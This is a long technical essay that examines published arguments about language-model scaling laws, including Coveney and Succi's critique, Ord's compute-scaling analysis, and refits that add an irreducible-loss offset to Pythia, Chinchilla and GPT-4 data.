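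The comparison is more favorable to language models than the table suggests. A text of 100 words with ten letters each is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. To achieve an exponent of 0.1 in that space, a grid method would need an order of 100, which Coveney and Succi call unimaginable. Monte Carlo achieves 1/2 because it estimates averages, and they note in passing that it does not usually aim to capture a single trajectory. A language model has to forecast well in every separate context, so 1/2 may not be a fair standard for it.

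Coveney and Succi use "wall" to mean a point beyond which more resources make the result worse. Their example is computing the slope of x⁴ with numbers of about seven digits. As the step shrinks, the error falls until the step is about 0.001, then grows because rounding errors dominate. The exponents of language models are still positive, so scaling has not hit a wall in this sense. Despite the paper's title, Coveney and Succi don't claim that the loss will stop falling. They consider it a marginal question whether scaling will ever hit a wall, because they think the exponents are already too small to be sustainable.

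They also try to explain why the exponents are small. A network can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that don't, which is part of what allows it to learn. These outputs may have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and an average over fat-tailed data converges slowly. In their worked example, a fat-tailed distribution with a cut-off at 100 needs 10,000 times as many samples as a bell curve for the same accuracy. That figure seems too high, because the calculation leaves out a fourth root that the paper's own definition requires, and including it reduces the factor to about ten. More importantly, they assume that the error still falls with the square root of the sample size. The fat tail therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by a constant but leaves the exponent at 1/2, so it can't explain an exponent of 0.1.

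Their other explanation uses a result by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo on spurious correlations, which are patterns that a random process could have produced. In a large enough collection of data, these vastly outnumber the real ones. For strings of 1,024 bits, Coveney and Succi put the ratio of real to spurious at about 10⁻³⁹. But this ratio is calculated over all possible strings, and people don't choose strings at random when they write, so it is hard to see how it could determine the exponent for actual text.

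### Loss as a pseudo-metric

The comparison depends on treating the loss as an error, which Coveney and Succi themselves say is "not entirely correct". Zero error in a simulation means the exact solution, but zero loss is not obviously the best target for a language model, and they warn that pushing the loss too low can make the results worse. A slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm, especially in intermediate reasoning that the model can revise. They therefore call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and add that a falling loss doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

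They concede that a falling loss is not a reliable sign of success, but they don't seem to allow that this also makes a slow fall unreliable as a sign of failure. They answer that the difference between loss and error would "melt away" if models had to do quantitative science and mathematics. This has some merit, because the answers to mathematics problems have zero entropy. But the exponents in the argument come from web text, where the entropy is well above zero. They would need exponents for scientific tasks to support a claim about reliability in science, and the paper doesn't give any.

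The paper deals mainly with language models trained to predict text. Coveney and Succi say that the loss is an even weaker measure of performance for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They still thought it highly unlikely that systems built from language models would scale sustainably, a forecast that later results in mathematics have made harder to defend.

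### Ord and the million-fold halving

Ord set out his argument in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), which starts from the 2020 plot of loss against compute. The loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days, a factor of a million. This matches the exponent of 0.050, which implies that halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as much compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as about the 11th and the number of parameters as about the 13th. He points out that computer scientists rarely encounter powers above 3 and would rarely call a problem with such high powers tractable.

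Unlike the reductions that Coveney and Succi discuss, this halving actually happened. It was measured on small models, so it does not depend on the choice of formula. The 2020 compute law predicts that the loss will halve again, from 3 to 1.5, at 100,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Ord's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is 2 × 10²⁵, so the law predicts a loss below 1.5 for a training run of that size. But Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail at a loss of about 1.7 nats, which it would reach before the end of this second million-fold increase in compute.

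Ord also considers whether better algorithms help. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. At those rates, a million-fold increase would take ten years from compute alone and five to six years from both together. Ord objects that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the power law and leave the exponent unchanged. He is right about the exponent, but a cost that falls by two-thirds every year greatly affects whether a company can afford the next step.

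His conclusion is less severe than Coveney and Succi's. He calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling" and accepts that the practical benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures. A company could reasonably pay a thousand times more for a model if it could replace a large share of human labour. He also thinks the inefficiency of current methods is a reason to expect better ones, since people learn to think without reading the entire internet.

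The essay's main text never mentions an irreducible loss. Ord's later essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, suggests that a model's current loss could represent how much information it still has to gain. This counts the unpredictable part of text as learnable. Only about an eighth of Chinchilla's own loss is reducible, according to the original Chinchilla constants.

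### What Ord defended in February 2026

By February 2026, Ord's *The Scaling Series* had extended the argument from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, to two newer uses of compute, reinforcement learning and inference. His points about these do not depend on the 2020 exponents. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a whole answer before it learns whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that this reduces the information a model can gain per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Inference is the computation a model performs each time it answers a question. Ord finds that most recent gains in reasoning come from longer chains of thought, which add to the cost of every answer.

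The Effective Altruism Forum republished the essays that month, and Ord answered questions in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). On 3 February he wrote that all forms of compute scaling bring steady gains from exponentially growing inputs, so each must eventually run out. He thought pre-training was already running out, and that this could happen even if the scaling laws for loss continued to hold. He was neutral on whether they would. He added that new forms of scaling might take over from old ones, as successive technologies had kept Moore's law going. He guessed that scaling's contribution to AI progress would fall by about half, and expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026.

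This position is more careful than the one in the original essay, because it is about useful capabilities and budgets. But Ord still relied on the original calculation. When a reader asked about an OpenAI chart in which compute and revenue both tripled each year, Ord replied that compute has to double 20 times for the loss to halve, so it would be surprising if more compute had caused revenue to rise in proportion. He thought it more likely that the growing revenue was paying for the compute. He didn't mention an irreducible loss in the thread either.

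### Objections to zero loss as the target

Succi and colleagues report that critics of the 2025 paper repeatedly objected that training does not aim for zero loss, and that developers usually stop it earlier to prevent overfitting. A model overfits when it memorizes its training examples and gets worse on new ones. The objection is to the premise that loss is like the error of a simulation, which should vanish as the grid becomes finer. In June 2026, Succi and colleagues replied that the exponent still measures efficiency, whether or not the goal is zero loss.

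The objection, as critics state it, is fairly weak. Overfitting means that the loss on the training text keeps falling while the loss on new text rises. The scaling laws describe the loss on new text, and developers don't stop a training run because that loss is too low.

A better objection is that even a perfect model can't reach zero loss. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Manheim asked what it would look like if Ord were wrong and the required resources grew more slowly. He answered that this is "conceptually impossible". Training text contains things no one can predict, such as tables of random numbers, typing errors and the choice between two words with the same meaning, so the lowest possible loss is probably well above zero. This is a reason to doubt the premise that a developer can always halve the loss again by paying enough.

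The models of Kaplan and colleagues chose from 50,257 tokens, so a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. If the minimum loss is about 1.7 nats, as they conjectured, no method can reduce the loss from that starting point by more than a factor of about six. The tenfold reduction in Coveney and Succi's example would then be impossible. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if a task requires a loss below the limit set by its subjective component, no combination of scaling and added context will be enough, and the only remedy is to redefine the task.

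Manheim also argues that some text inherently takes a lot of computation to predict. If a list gives large numbers followed by their two prime factors, the writer could easily have made it by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor each number to predict the primes, and the work grows steeply with their size. Essays, computer programs and proofs can be like this too, because people often write the beginning after they know the end.

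Still, "conceptually impossible" is too strong, because a minimum loss limits how far the loss can fall but not how quickly a model approaches that minimum. A learning method whose reducible loss falls with an exponent of 1/2 is easy to imagine, and it would scale far better than anything in the 2020 paper. The factoring example does concern speed, but few texts are lists of factored numbers, and Manheim doesn't estimate how much of the loss comes from such problems. His objection refutes the demand that total loss keep falling indefinitely, but it doesn't show whether current methods lower the reducible loss efficiently.

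### Loss and usefulness

A commenter replying to Manheim in the same thread objected instead that loss is not closely connected to the abilities people care about. The commenter asked what loss a model would need before it could do innovative research in neuroscience, and how anyone could know in advance. The commenter also complained that news reports of an AI slowdown in 2024 had confused three things laboratories might have found: that loss was falling more slowly than the scaling laws predicted, that other measures were improving more slowly, or simply that new models felt less impressive. Manheim strongly agreed, and found it surprising that loss and ability were as closely correlated as they are.

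This challenges the inference that reliability improves slowly because loss does. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that one token in every hundred decides whether an answer is right, and that a model raises the probability it gives to the correct token from 50% to 95%. If it picks tokens according to these probabilities, its error rate falls tenfold, from 50% to 5%. The loss on that token falls by 0.64 nats, but the average over all hundred tokens falls by only 0.0064 nats, or about 0.3% for a model with a loss of 2 nats. The example shows only that a small change in loss doesn't rule out such an improvement, not that scaling delivers one.

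The objection also weakens the case for scaling. If loss is a poor guide to usefulness, a smooth loss curve doesn't show that the next model will be worth its cost. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on held-out text from a fixed source, as a function of model size and the amount of training text. People often mistake them for laws about scaling in general. Ord had already accepted much of this in January 2025, when he wrote that real-world impacts might scale much better than the measures of quality. Coveney and Succi's argument depends more on the link between loss and reliability than his does, because their conclusion is about the accuracy of scientific work.

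### The pure power law for total loss

Both arguments assume that the total loss follows L = A/x^α. Coveney and Succi plot this formula from 10¹⁴ parameters, where it gives a loss of 1, to 10²⁴, where it gives 0.1. If the irreducible loss is anywhere near 1.7 nats per token, no model could reach any point on that curve. The later Chinchilla formula includes an irreducible loss and has much larger exponents than the 2020 paper's formula, but Coveney and Succi write that the Chinchilla work conveys "essentially the same message" as that paper.

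In the Forethought essay, Ord notes that the Chinchilla curve of loss against compute is not straight on log-log axes. He infers that the required resources grow faster than any power law, "meaning even worse scaling". Barkeshli and colleagues point out that an irreducible loss, E, produces such a curve. Under the offset formula, reaching a total loss L takes compute proportional to (L − E)^(−1/γ), where γ is the exponent for compute. This grows without limit as L approaches E, so Ord is right that the compute needed for accuracy, as he defines it, rises faster than any power. But his accuracy can never exceed 1/E, which is 0.59 with the original Chinchilla constants, and the required compute rises so steeply because the model is approaching the lowest possible loss.

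Evidence against a pure power law for total loss was also growing by late 2025. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the law predicts. The study divides the loss into three components and measures them in 32 models whose sizes span five orders of magnitude. Only one component shrank according to a power law, and the other two hardly changed. That component makes up most of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones. A power law plus a constant behaves the same way, although the study's components are not the entropy and divergence in the offset formula.

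If the total loss does contain such a constant, developers could not keep halving it by applying the factors of 1,024 or one million again. Ord's measured halving from 6 to 3 is still valid, but the exponent behind it doesn't show how much compute it would take to remove the remaining reducible loss. Estimating that requires fitting the same measurements with and without the constant, which neither critique did.

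## January and February 2026: the same data fitted with and without the offset

Two papers fitted the same losses twice, once with a pure power law and once with an added offset, which neither critique had done. Barkeshli and colleagues (January 2026) mainly studied parameters and data, and Ferbach and colleagues (February 2026) studied compute.

### The Pythia models

Pythia is a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so differences in loss between them should mostly reflect their size. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of seven of these models on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. They left out the largest because it did not fit the trend. A straight line through the other six on log-log axes gave an exponent of 0.083 for N, close to the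 0.076 of Kaplan and colleagues. Their theory predicts that the loss minus a constant follows a power law, but their fit had no constant.

When Barkeshli and colleagues added an offset to a fit of six Pythia models, the exponent nearly doubled and the mean squared error fell almost tenfold. The same increase would raise Michaud and colleagues' exponent from 0.083 to about 0.16. But Michaud and colleagues count only non-embedding parameters, while Barkeshli and colleagues count all of them. Including the embeddings raises the smallest model from 19 million parameters to 70 million and hardly changes the largest, so the same fall in loss occurs over a shorter range of N. A rough conversion to total parameters gives an exponent of about 0.11 without the offset and 0.2 with it. Both are still well below the 0.35 of the Chinchilla refit.

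An extra constant always improves a fit, but if the six points were a straight line plus independent noise, it would reduce the error at least tenfold in only 1–2% of cases. This is fairly good evidence of curvature, but it comes from very few points. The missing seventh model also matters, because a straight line and a flattening curve differ most at the ends of the range.

The constant in this fit includes the loss due to limited training data as well as the irreducible loss, E. When D is fixed, the Chinchilla formula reduces to a power law in N plus the constant E + B/D^β. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and 300 billion tokens, that sum is 1.95 nats, compared with 1.82 for E alone.

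Later work on Pythia used the loss of each model throughout training, which gives many more points than six final losses. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted a constant plus a power of training time to four of the models and found exponents of 0.31 to 0.37. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that each model's loss approaches its own positive floor, which is lower for larger models, and that fits without this floor give unreliable exponents. Its fits with a floor for three models from another open family, OLMo-2, give exponents of 0.30 to 0.36. These exponents are for training time and can't be compared directly with the 0.083 for parameters. A single model's floor also includes whatever loss its limited size causes. But leaving out the floor distorts the exponent for training time as well.

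### One data exponent or many

Barkeshli and colleagues also refitted the 240 Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. The usual formula, with one exponent for parameters and one for data, had a mean squared error of 4.77 × 10⁻⁴. They then fitted a separate offset law in D for each model size, with its own constant and exponent. Most of the data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6. After they excluded two extreme outliers, the mean was 0.41 and the standard deviation 0.085. The mean squared error fell to 7.76 × 10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the earlier value. They could not do the same for parameters because too few runs used the same amount of data.

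Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that it is more accurate to let the data exponent vary with model size, though they acknowledge that so many extra constants were bound to reduce the error. The errors correspond to typical misses of about 0.022 and 0.009 nats, but the reconstructed losses are only accurate to about 0.01 nats, so the separate fits may be fitting errors in the reconstruction. Each fit also estimates its constant from a small number of runs, and a slightly wrong constant shifts the exponent. In the invented example, an error of 0.1 nats changed the exponent by up to a third. The standard deviation of the exponents here is about a fifth of their mean, so much of the spread could be noise.

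Predicting runs that were not used in the fit is a fairer test. Barkeshli and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the runs, fitted the rest, and repeated this 20 times. A small neural network and a second flexible method, neither of which assumes a formula for the loss, had almost half the squared error of the Chinchilla formula on the runs set aside. The formula therefore seems to miss a real pattern in the data.

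Barkeshli and colleagues used the neural network to find the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted an offset law to the results. The exponent for compute was 0.16, close to the 0.178 from the formula. This agreement is reassuring, although they had to choose the range of budgets by hand because the network was unreliable near the edges of the data.

They also trained their own two-layer transformers on educational web pages, with a context of only 100 tokens. The mean exponent was 0.354 for parameters (range 0.29 to 0.46) and 0.511 for data (range 0.48 to 0.55). With four layers, the means were 0.391 and 0.550. The two-layer parameter exponent is close to Chinchilla's, so a value near 0.35 doesn't require a deep model or a long context.

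The exponents depend on how the models are trained. Another set of two-layer models used maximal update parameterization, a rule for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. The mean parameter exponent rose to 0.501, and the mean data exponent fell to 0.408. The context length and batch size also differed, so the new rule may not be the only cause. If the Chinchilla formula holds, the compute exponent is 0.209 for the earlier models and 0.225 for these. A 40% increase in the parameter exponent would then have very little effect on the compute needed for training.

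### Why the loss should curve on a log-log plot

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the irreducible loss makes the total loss flatten on log-log axes, so a scaling law should not appear as the straight line that researchers often present. They consider a fit that forces a line through the total loss less accurate and badly biased. They note that Henighan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.07 for language from a fit without an offset, and they expect that adding one would raise the exponent in the same way.

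Subtracting E first and fitting a line to the remainder would require a very accurate E. An error in E distorts the values for the largest models most, because they have the least reducible loss, and these models are also the most informative about future scaling. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore fit the curve directly to the measured losses and estimate E together with the exponent.

For the two-layer models, a power law fitted the data better than an exponential decline towards a constant. Its squared error was 11 times lower when N varied and 53 times lower when D varied. Both forms include a constant, so this comparison doesn't rule out a curve that bends for some other reason.

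The offset formula may be incomplete. Barkeshli and colleagues found that in nearly all cases, including the Chinchilla data, the fitted constants changed with the range of scales they used. If the formula were exactly right, a shorter range would make the estimated exponent noisier but would not shift it systematically. Their confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty from the choice of range.

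### Exponents for compute

In an appendix to their paper on training algorithms, Ferbach and colleagues collected compute exponents from ten earlier studies. For five of the studies, they read the values off published figures. The exponents from pure power laws all lie between 0.048 and 0.056, except GPT-4's, although the studies used different texts, model designs and training methods. They list Chinchilla twice, at about 0.05 without an offset and 0.154 with one.

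The local exponent explains the difference for Chinchilla. Under the original constants, the lowest achievable loss is about 3.02 nats at 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and 2.20 at 3 × 10²¹, the smallest and largest of the nine fixed budgets in that study. A straight line between these two points on log-log axes has a slope of 0.051, although the law that gives both losses has an exponent of 0.155.

The close agreement among the other studies is harder to explain, because if the loss has a large offset, studies that reach larger budgets should find shallower lines. The compute used for each study's largest model ranges from about 10²⁰ operations in the study by Porian and colleagues to 4.5 × 10²³ in one by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but their exponents are almost the same, at 0.050 and 0.048. This isn't a clean test, since most models in a scaling study are much smaller than its largest one, and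 Pearce and Song showed that leaving out the embeddings can hide the bend. The survey also marks one exponent of 0.052, from a study of model width and depth, as coming from a fit with an irreducible loss. If that label is correct, an offset doesn't always lead to a much larger exponent.

The survey's best evidence for an offset comes from GPT-4. OpenAI published a plot of loss on its internal code against compute for GPT-4 and much smaller models. It had fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI didn't publish the constants, so Ferbach and colleagues extracted the points from the plot with circle-detection software. A pure power law fitted to these points has an exponent of 0.067 and accounts for 96% of the variation in loss (an R² of 0.96). Adding an offset of about 0.92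 bits per word raises the exponent to 0.120 and R² to 0.9999.

These points span about ten orders of magnitude of compute, far more than in most studies, so a straight line is unlikely to be mistaken for a curve. OpenAI also used the offset formula to predict a result before it was known, while most fits only describe known results. But the plot shows loss on code, which may have a different exponent from ordinary prose.

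Ferbach and colleagues then fitted their own runs, which included nine models trained on web text with 20 tokens per parameter. For AdamW, the standard training algorithm, the exponent is 0.043 without an offset (0.044 in the paper's text) and 0.065 with one. The fitted offset is 0.98 nats, far below Chinchilla's 1.69 to 1.82, and R² rises only from 0.9988 to 0.9998. Adding the offset raises the exponent by about half in these runs, compared with a tripling in the Chinchilla data.

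### An offset or a change of slope

Ferbach and colleagues doubt that a single exponent can describe these losses, with or without an offset. They prefer a broken power law, which they write as a constant plus two power-law terms:

L = a + b/C^c + e/C^f.

The term with the larger exponent matters most at small scale, and the term with the smaller exponent dominates at large scale. The paper gives exponents of about 0.115 for small scale and 0.032 for large scale, and a constant of about 0.1 nats. On this account, the loss curve flattens because progress enters a slower phase, and the irreducible loss could be close to zero. The common exponent of 0.05 would then be an average over the two phases.

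The exponents depend on how one counts compute. Counting only the non-embedding parameters gives 0.125 and 0.034, while adding the network's final layer gives 0.211 and 0.030. That layer accounts for about 73% of the compute in the smallest model but 5% in the largest. Much of the fast phase may therefore reflect the design of the small models.

When the count excludes the final layer, the broken power law fits no better than a single power law with an offset, and both have an R² of about 0.9998. The evidence for a broken law comes from the count that includes the final layer, where its R² is 0.99996, compared with 0.9971 for the published offset fit. That offset fit has an exponent of 0.074 and an offset of 1.05 nats.

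However, the published offset fit doesn't seem to be the best one. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the fit with different upper limits on the offset. With a limit of 1.00, the fitted offset was 0.37 and the exponent was 0.055. With a limit of 2.00, they were 0.89 and 0.068, and with the default limit, 95% of the lowest loss, they were 1.05 and 0.074. They interpret this as evidence that the data don't determine a single exponent. But a limit of 2.00 allows an offset of 1.05, so a procedure that found the best fit should have returned the same answer with that limit as with the default. It probably stopped too early, as the original Chinchilla code did.

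The paper's own constants make it possible to check this. The broken power law reproduces the measured losses almost exactly, so it can stand in for them. With C in petaflop-hours, a unit of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, the offset law

L = 1.75 + 1.44/C^0.118

stays within 0.01 nats of the broken law at all nine model sizes. The published offset fit misses by about 0.07 nats at the smallest size. A better fit to the same runs therefore has an exponent of about 0.12 and an irreducible loss close to Chinchilla's. Leaving out the final layer straightens the curve and lowers both numbers, much as leaving out the embeddings did in Pearce and Song's simulations. Since the final layer's computation is a real cost, 0.12 is probably the better estimate for these models.

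*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proves a general result that explains why the two formulas are so hard to separate. For any sum of power laws with positive coefficients, the slope on log-log axes is an average of the exponents, weighted by each term's share of the total. The slope changes with scale at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. An offset counts as a term with exponent zero, as Succi and colleagues also note. With w as the share of the faster term in a sum of two power laws with exponents c and f, the slope therefore changes at these rates:

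offset law: α² × (E/L) × (1 − E/L)

two power laws: (c − f)² × w × (1 − w).

Both formulas produce a curve that flattens steadily. With the right constants, they can be nearly identical over the four orders of magnitude that Ferbach and colleagues covered, so the curvature rules out a pure power law but doesn't show what should replace it. Under either formula, a straight line predicts too low a loss at larger scales.

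The two explanations give different predictions beyond the range of the data. At a million petaflop-hours, the broken law with the final layer included predicts a loss of 1.90 nats, and the offset law predicts 2.03. The broken law falls below 1.75, the limit of the offset law, at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between two and three times Ord's figure for GPT-4. The loss on the broken law keeps falling after that, but its exponent is only 0.03, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by less than 7%. If a change of slope is the real cause of the curvature, the small exponents of 2020 overstate how quickly loss falls with compute for large models.

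### How large the bias is

The table gives the results for each dataset. The last row uses the recalculated offset law.

| Data | Resource | Exponent without offset | Exponent with offset | Quality of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Pythia models | N | 0.083 (non-embedding parameters) | nearly twice as large (all parameters) | squared error almost ten times lower with the offset |
| Chinchilla | C | 0.05 | 0.154 | no comparison reported |
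| GPT-4, read off OpenAI's plot | C | 0.067 | 0.120 | R² rises from 0.96 to 0.9999 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, no final layer | C | 0.043 | 0.065 | R² rises from 0.9988 to 0.9998 |
| Ferbach and colleagues, final layer included | C | 0.048 | 0.074 | R² rises from 0.9928 to 0.9971 |
| The same runs, recalculated | C | 0.048 | about 0.12 | within 0.01 nats of the broken power law |

Including the offset raises the exponent in every row, by a factor of 1.5 to about 3. The increase depends on how much of the loss is reducible over the fitted range. In the Chinchilla example, the reducible share falls from 44% at the smallest budget to 23% at the largest, so a straight-line fit gives about a third of the exponent. With the offset of 0.98 nats that Ferbach and colleagues fitted, the share falls only from 75% to 61%, and a straight-line fit gives about two-thirds. No single factor can therefore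 convert published exponents from one kind of fit to the other.

The corrected exponents for compute also vary, from 0.065 to 0.154, while almost all the uncorrected ones are close to 0.05. The pure power law gives a biased but stable summary of the measured losses. The offset fit describes the curve better, but its exponent depends on an estimate of E that can change by most of a nat when one layer is added to the compute count.

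## June 2026: the argument that the offset does not make scaling sustainable

Coveney and Succi's 2025 critique did not include an irreducible loss. In June 2026 they added one in work with Alex Hansen, a physicist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the loss levels off at a positive value and that the true exponent is about 1/3. They argue that scaling is still unsustainable in practice, because at current model sizes the irreducible part makes up most of the loss, and the total loss therefore falls about as slowly as the small exponents suggested.

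The paper's algebra is correct, and Chinchilla's constants support its claim about total loss. But its conclusion about sustainability needs a further step that the paper doesn't supply.

### Convergence to zero error

Succi and colleagues first defend the comparison with numerical simulation. Numerical analysts expect a simulation's error to vanish as the grid becomes infinitely fine, a requirement called consistency. If the error levels off at a positive value instead, they suspect the method. The usual cause, according to Succi and colleagues, is a grid that breaks a symmetry of the original equations. On a square grid, for example, a simulated fluid might flow more easily along the grid lines than diagonally, and a finer grid would not fix this. Succi and colleagues interpret a loss that stays positive in the same way. In their view, anyone who says that machine learning can ignore the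 limit of zero loss is exempting it from a basic requirement of scientific computing.

Even a perfect predictor of text has a positive loss, which is a problem for this argument. Hoffmann and colleagues define E in an appendix as the lowest loss any function can achieve, so only their terms for limited size and limited training are errors in the numerical analyst's sense. A language model is trained to reproduce the probabilities of the next token, and if its loss converges to the entropy, it meets the consistency requirement.

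This reply only partly answers the worry, because a fitted E also includes any loss that a family of models can't remove at any size. Some of the offset could therefore be the sort of flaw that numerical analysts look for, and a loss curve alone can't show how much.

Succi and colleagues are willing to treat the loss as a rough measure that need not go to zero, and their conclusion doesn't rest on consistency. They say the question is then efficiency, meaning how fast the error falls as resources grow. This is a better question, and the answer depends on which quantity counts as the error.

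### Where the small exponents and the objection came from

The paper presents the offset as an objection that other researchers had raised, and it gets two attributions wrong. It credits the small exponents to Anthropic and calls the range from 0.05 to 0.1 the "A" regime, in contrast to a "C" regime for Chinchilla. The exponents come from the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. Several of them helped found Anthropic in 2021, which may explain the mistake.

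The paper cites *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) for the claim that ignoring the offset biased those exponents, but that work doesn't make the claim. It argues that a network stores far more concepts than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another, and that wider networks have a lower loss because this interference shrinks as the vectors gain dimensions.

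The paper does use an offset. Liu and colleagues measured the losses of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four collections of text. Plotted against one divided by the width, the losses lay close to straight lines that did not reach zero at infinite width. They suggest that the uncertainty in language itself could be the reason. They therefore fitted a power of the width plus a constant, with the same exponent for all the models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and text. The exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. In these families the parameter count N grows roughly as the 2.5th power of the width, so this corresponds to an exponent of about 0.36 for N, close to the Chinchilla value. But they do not say that earlier exponents were too small because of a missing constant.

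They write that scaling of this kind may be reaching its limits, "not because increasing model dimension is impossible, but because it is inefficient", which puts them closer to their critics on this point than the citation suggests.

Barkeshli and colleagues do make the claim of bias, in their two fits to the Pythia models. Other work from Liu and Gore's group also includes a constant but makes a different comparison. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues find an exponent near 1/3 for training time and compare it with Chinchilla's 0.28 for data, which already came from a fit with an offset. They attribute the difference to Chinchilla's learning-rate schedules. The algebra in the June paper does not depend on who first made the objection.

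### The rescaled loss and the threshold

Succi and colleagues write the loss as a function of x = 1/N, so that x shrinks as the resource grows. N stands for parameters, tokens or compute. With E for the irreducible loss and L₁ for the loss at N = 1, the offset formula is

L = E + (L₁ − E)x^α.

Dividing by L₁ and writing p for E/L₁ gives the rescaled loss

L/L₁ = p + (1 − p)x^α.

The constant term behaves like a power law with an exponent of zero, so the slope of the sum on log-log axes must lie between 0 and α. This slope is the local exponent, or in their terms the running exponent:

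running exponent = α(1 − p)x^α / (p + (1 − p)x^α).

At N = 1 it equals α(1 − p), and it falls towards zero as N grows.

The two terms of the rescaled loss are equal when (1 − p)x^α = p. Solving for N gives the threshold

N_crit = ((1 − p)/p)^(1/α),

which is a cube when α is 1/3. Far above this size the constant dominates. They also turn the formula round to find the largest p that would keep the steep exponent in charge at a given size. For N of a million it is about 0.01. They judge p to be well above that in practice, and conclude that the Chinchilla exponent is irrelevant to large models.

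For each of the four values of p that the paper plots, the table gives the threshold and the sizes at which the local exponent falls to 0.1 and 0.05, all with α = 1/3.

| p | Threshold | N at a local exponent of 0.1 | N at a local exponent of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 810 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 729 | 9,300 | 130,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,900 | 87,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.01 | 970,000 | 12 million | 180 million |

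At the threshold, the local exponent is α/2, or 0.167, which is well above the published range. It falls to 0.1 when N is about 13 times the threshold and to 0.05 at about 180 times, and it keeps falling after that. Calling the range from 0.05 to 0.1 a regime is therefore misleading, because it is a short stretch of the curve, covering a factor of about 14 in N, and the exponent never settles there.

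Kaplan and colleagues reported an almost constant exponent of 0.076 over six orders of magnitude in N, which the offset formula alone can't produce. Pearce and Song's simulations showed that leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count can straighten the curve, but the June paper doesn't mention this. Its account explains why an exponent measured at one scale could be small, but not why the exponent looked the same at every scale.

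Using 1/3 as the exponent for all three resources is also a mistake. That value fits parameters and data, but the exponent for compute is about half as large. *Neural Scaling Universality* derives 1/6 for compute and finds that the Chinchilla runs are consistent with that value. With α = 1/6, the threshold is a sixth power instead of a cube, and for p = 0.01 it rises from about a million operations to about 10¹². Even that is a trivial amount of computation, so the error is harmless here.

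### The threshold with Chinchilla's constants

Succi and colleagues infer that p is well above 0.01 because, in most applications, the loss falls by a factor of only about three as N grows by several orders of magnitude. They don't calculate p from a fitted law. Presumably they reason that the loss could fall much further if the constant were only 1% of the starting loss.

But p compares E with the loss at N = 1, a size at which nobody trains language models. The observed range starts at the smallest model trained, where the loss is already much closer to E. With unlimited data, the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues give a loss of 5.76 nats at a million parameters and 1.98 nats at ten billion. The loss therefore falls by just under half a decade over four decades of N, as the June paper describes, even though p is 0.0038.

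The refit formula gives a loss of 484 nats per token at N = 1, which is unrealistic because a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of only 10.8. The formula doesn't fall below 10.8 nats until N is about 93,000, so p depends on an extrapolation far outside the range where the formula makes sense.

What is meaningful is the threshold. Since (1 − p)/p equals A/E, with A the constant in A/N^α, the threshold can also be written as

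N_crit = (A/E)^(1/α),

and this is simply the size at which the reducible loss equals E. It doesn't depend on the unit in which N is counted, whereas p does. Measured from a million parameters instead of one, p is 0.32 and the threshold is 9.3, but now in millions of parameters. The mistake in the June paper is to take a p suited to the second unit and use it with the first. If p really were 0.1 at one parameter, the local exponent at 1.5 billion parameters, the largest model in the 2020 study, would be 0.003. The measured value was about thirty times larger.

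The next table gives the results for both sets of constants. The parameter rows are for unlimited data, the token rows are for a model of unlimited size, and the compute rows are for the best split of compute between model size and data. The last two columns describe a model of Chinchilla's size and training.

| Resource and fit | p | Threshold | Chinchilla as a multiple of the threshold | Local exponent at that scale |
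|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, original | 0.0041 | 10 million | 6,700 | 0.016 |
| Parameters, refit | 0.0038 | 9 million | 7,500 | 0.015 |
| Tokens, original | 0.0041 | 235 million | 6,000 | 0.022 |
| Tokens, refit | 0.0009 | 232 million | 6,000 | 0.015 |
| Compute, original | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations | 470,000 | 0.018 |
| Compute, refit | 0.0007 | 6 × 10¹⁷ operations | 930,000 | 0.014 |

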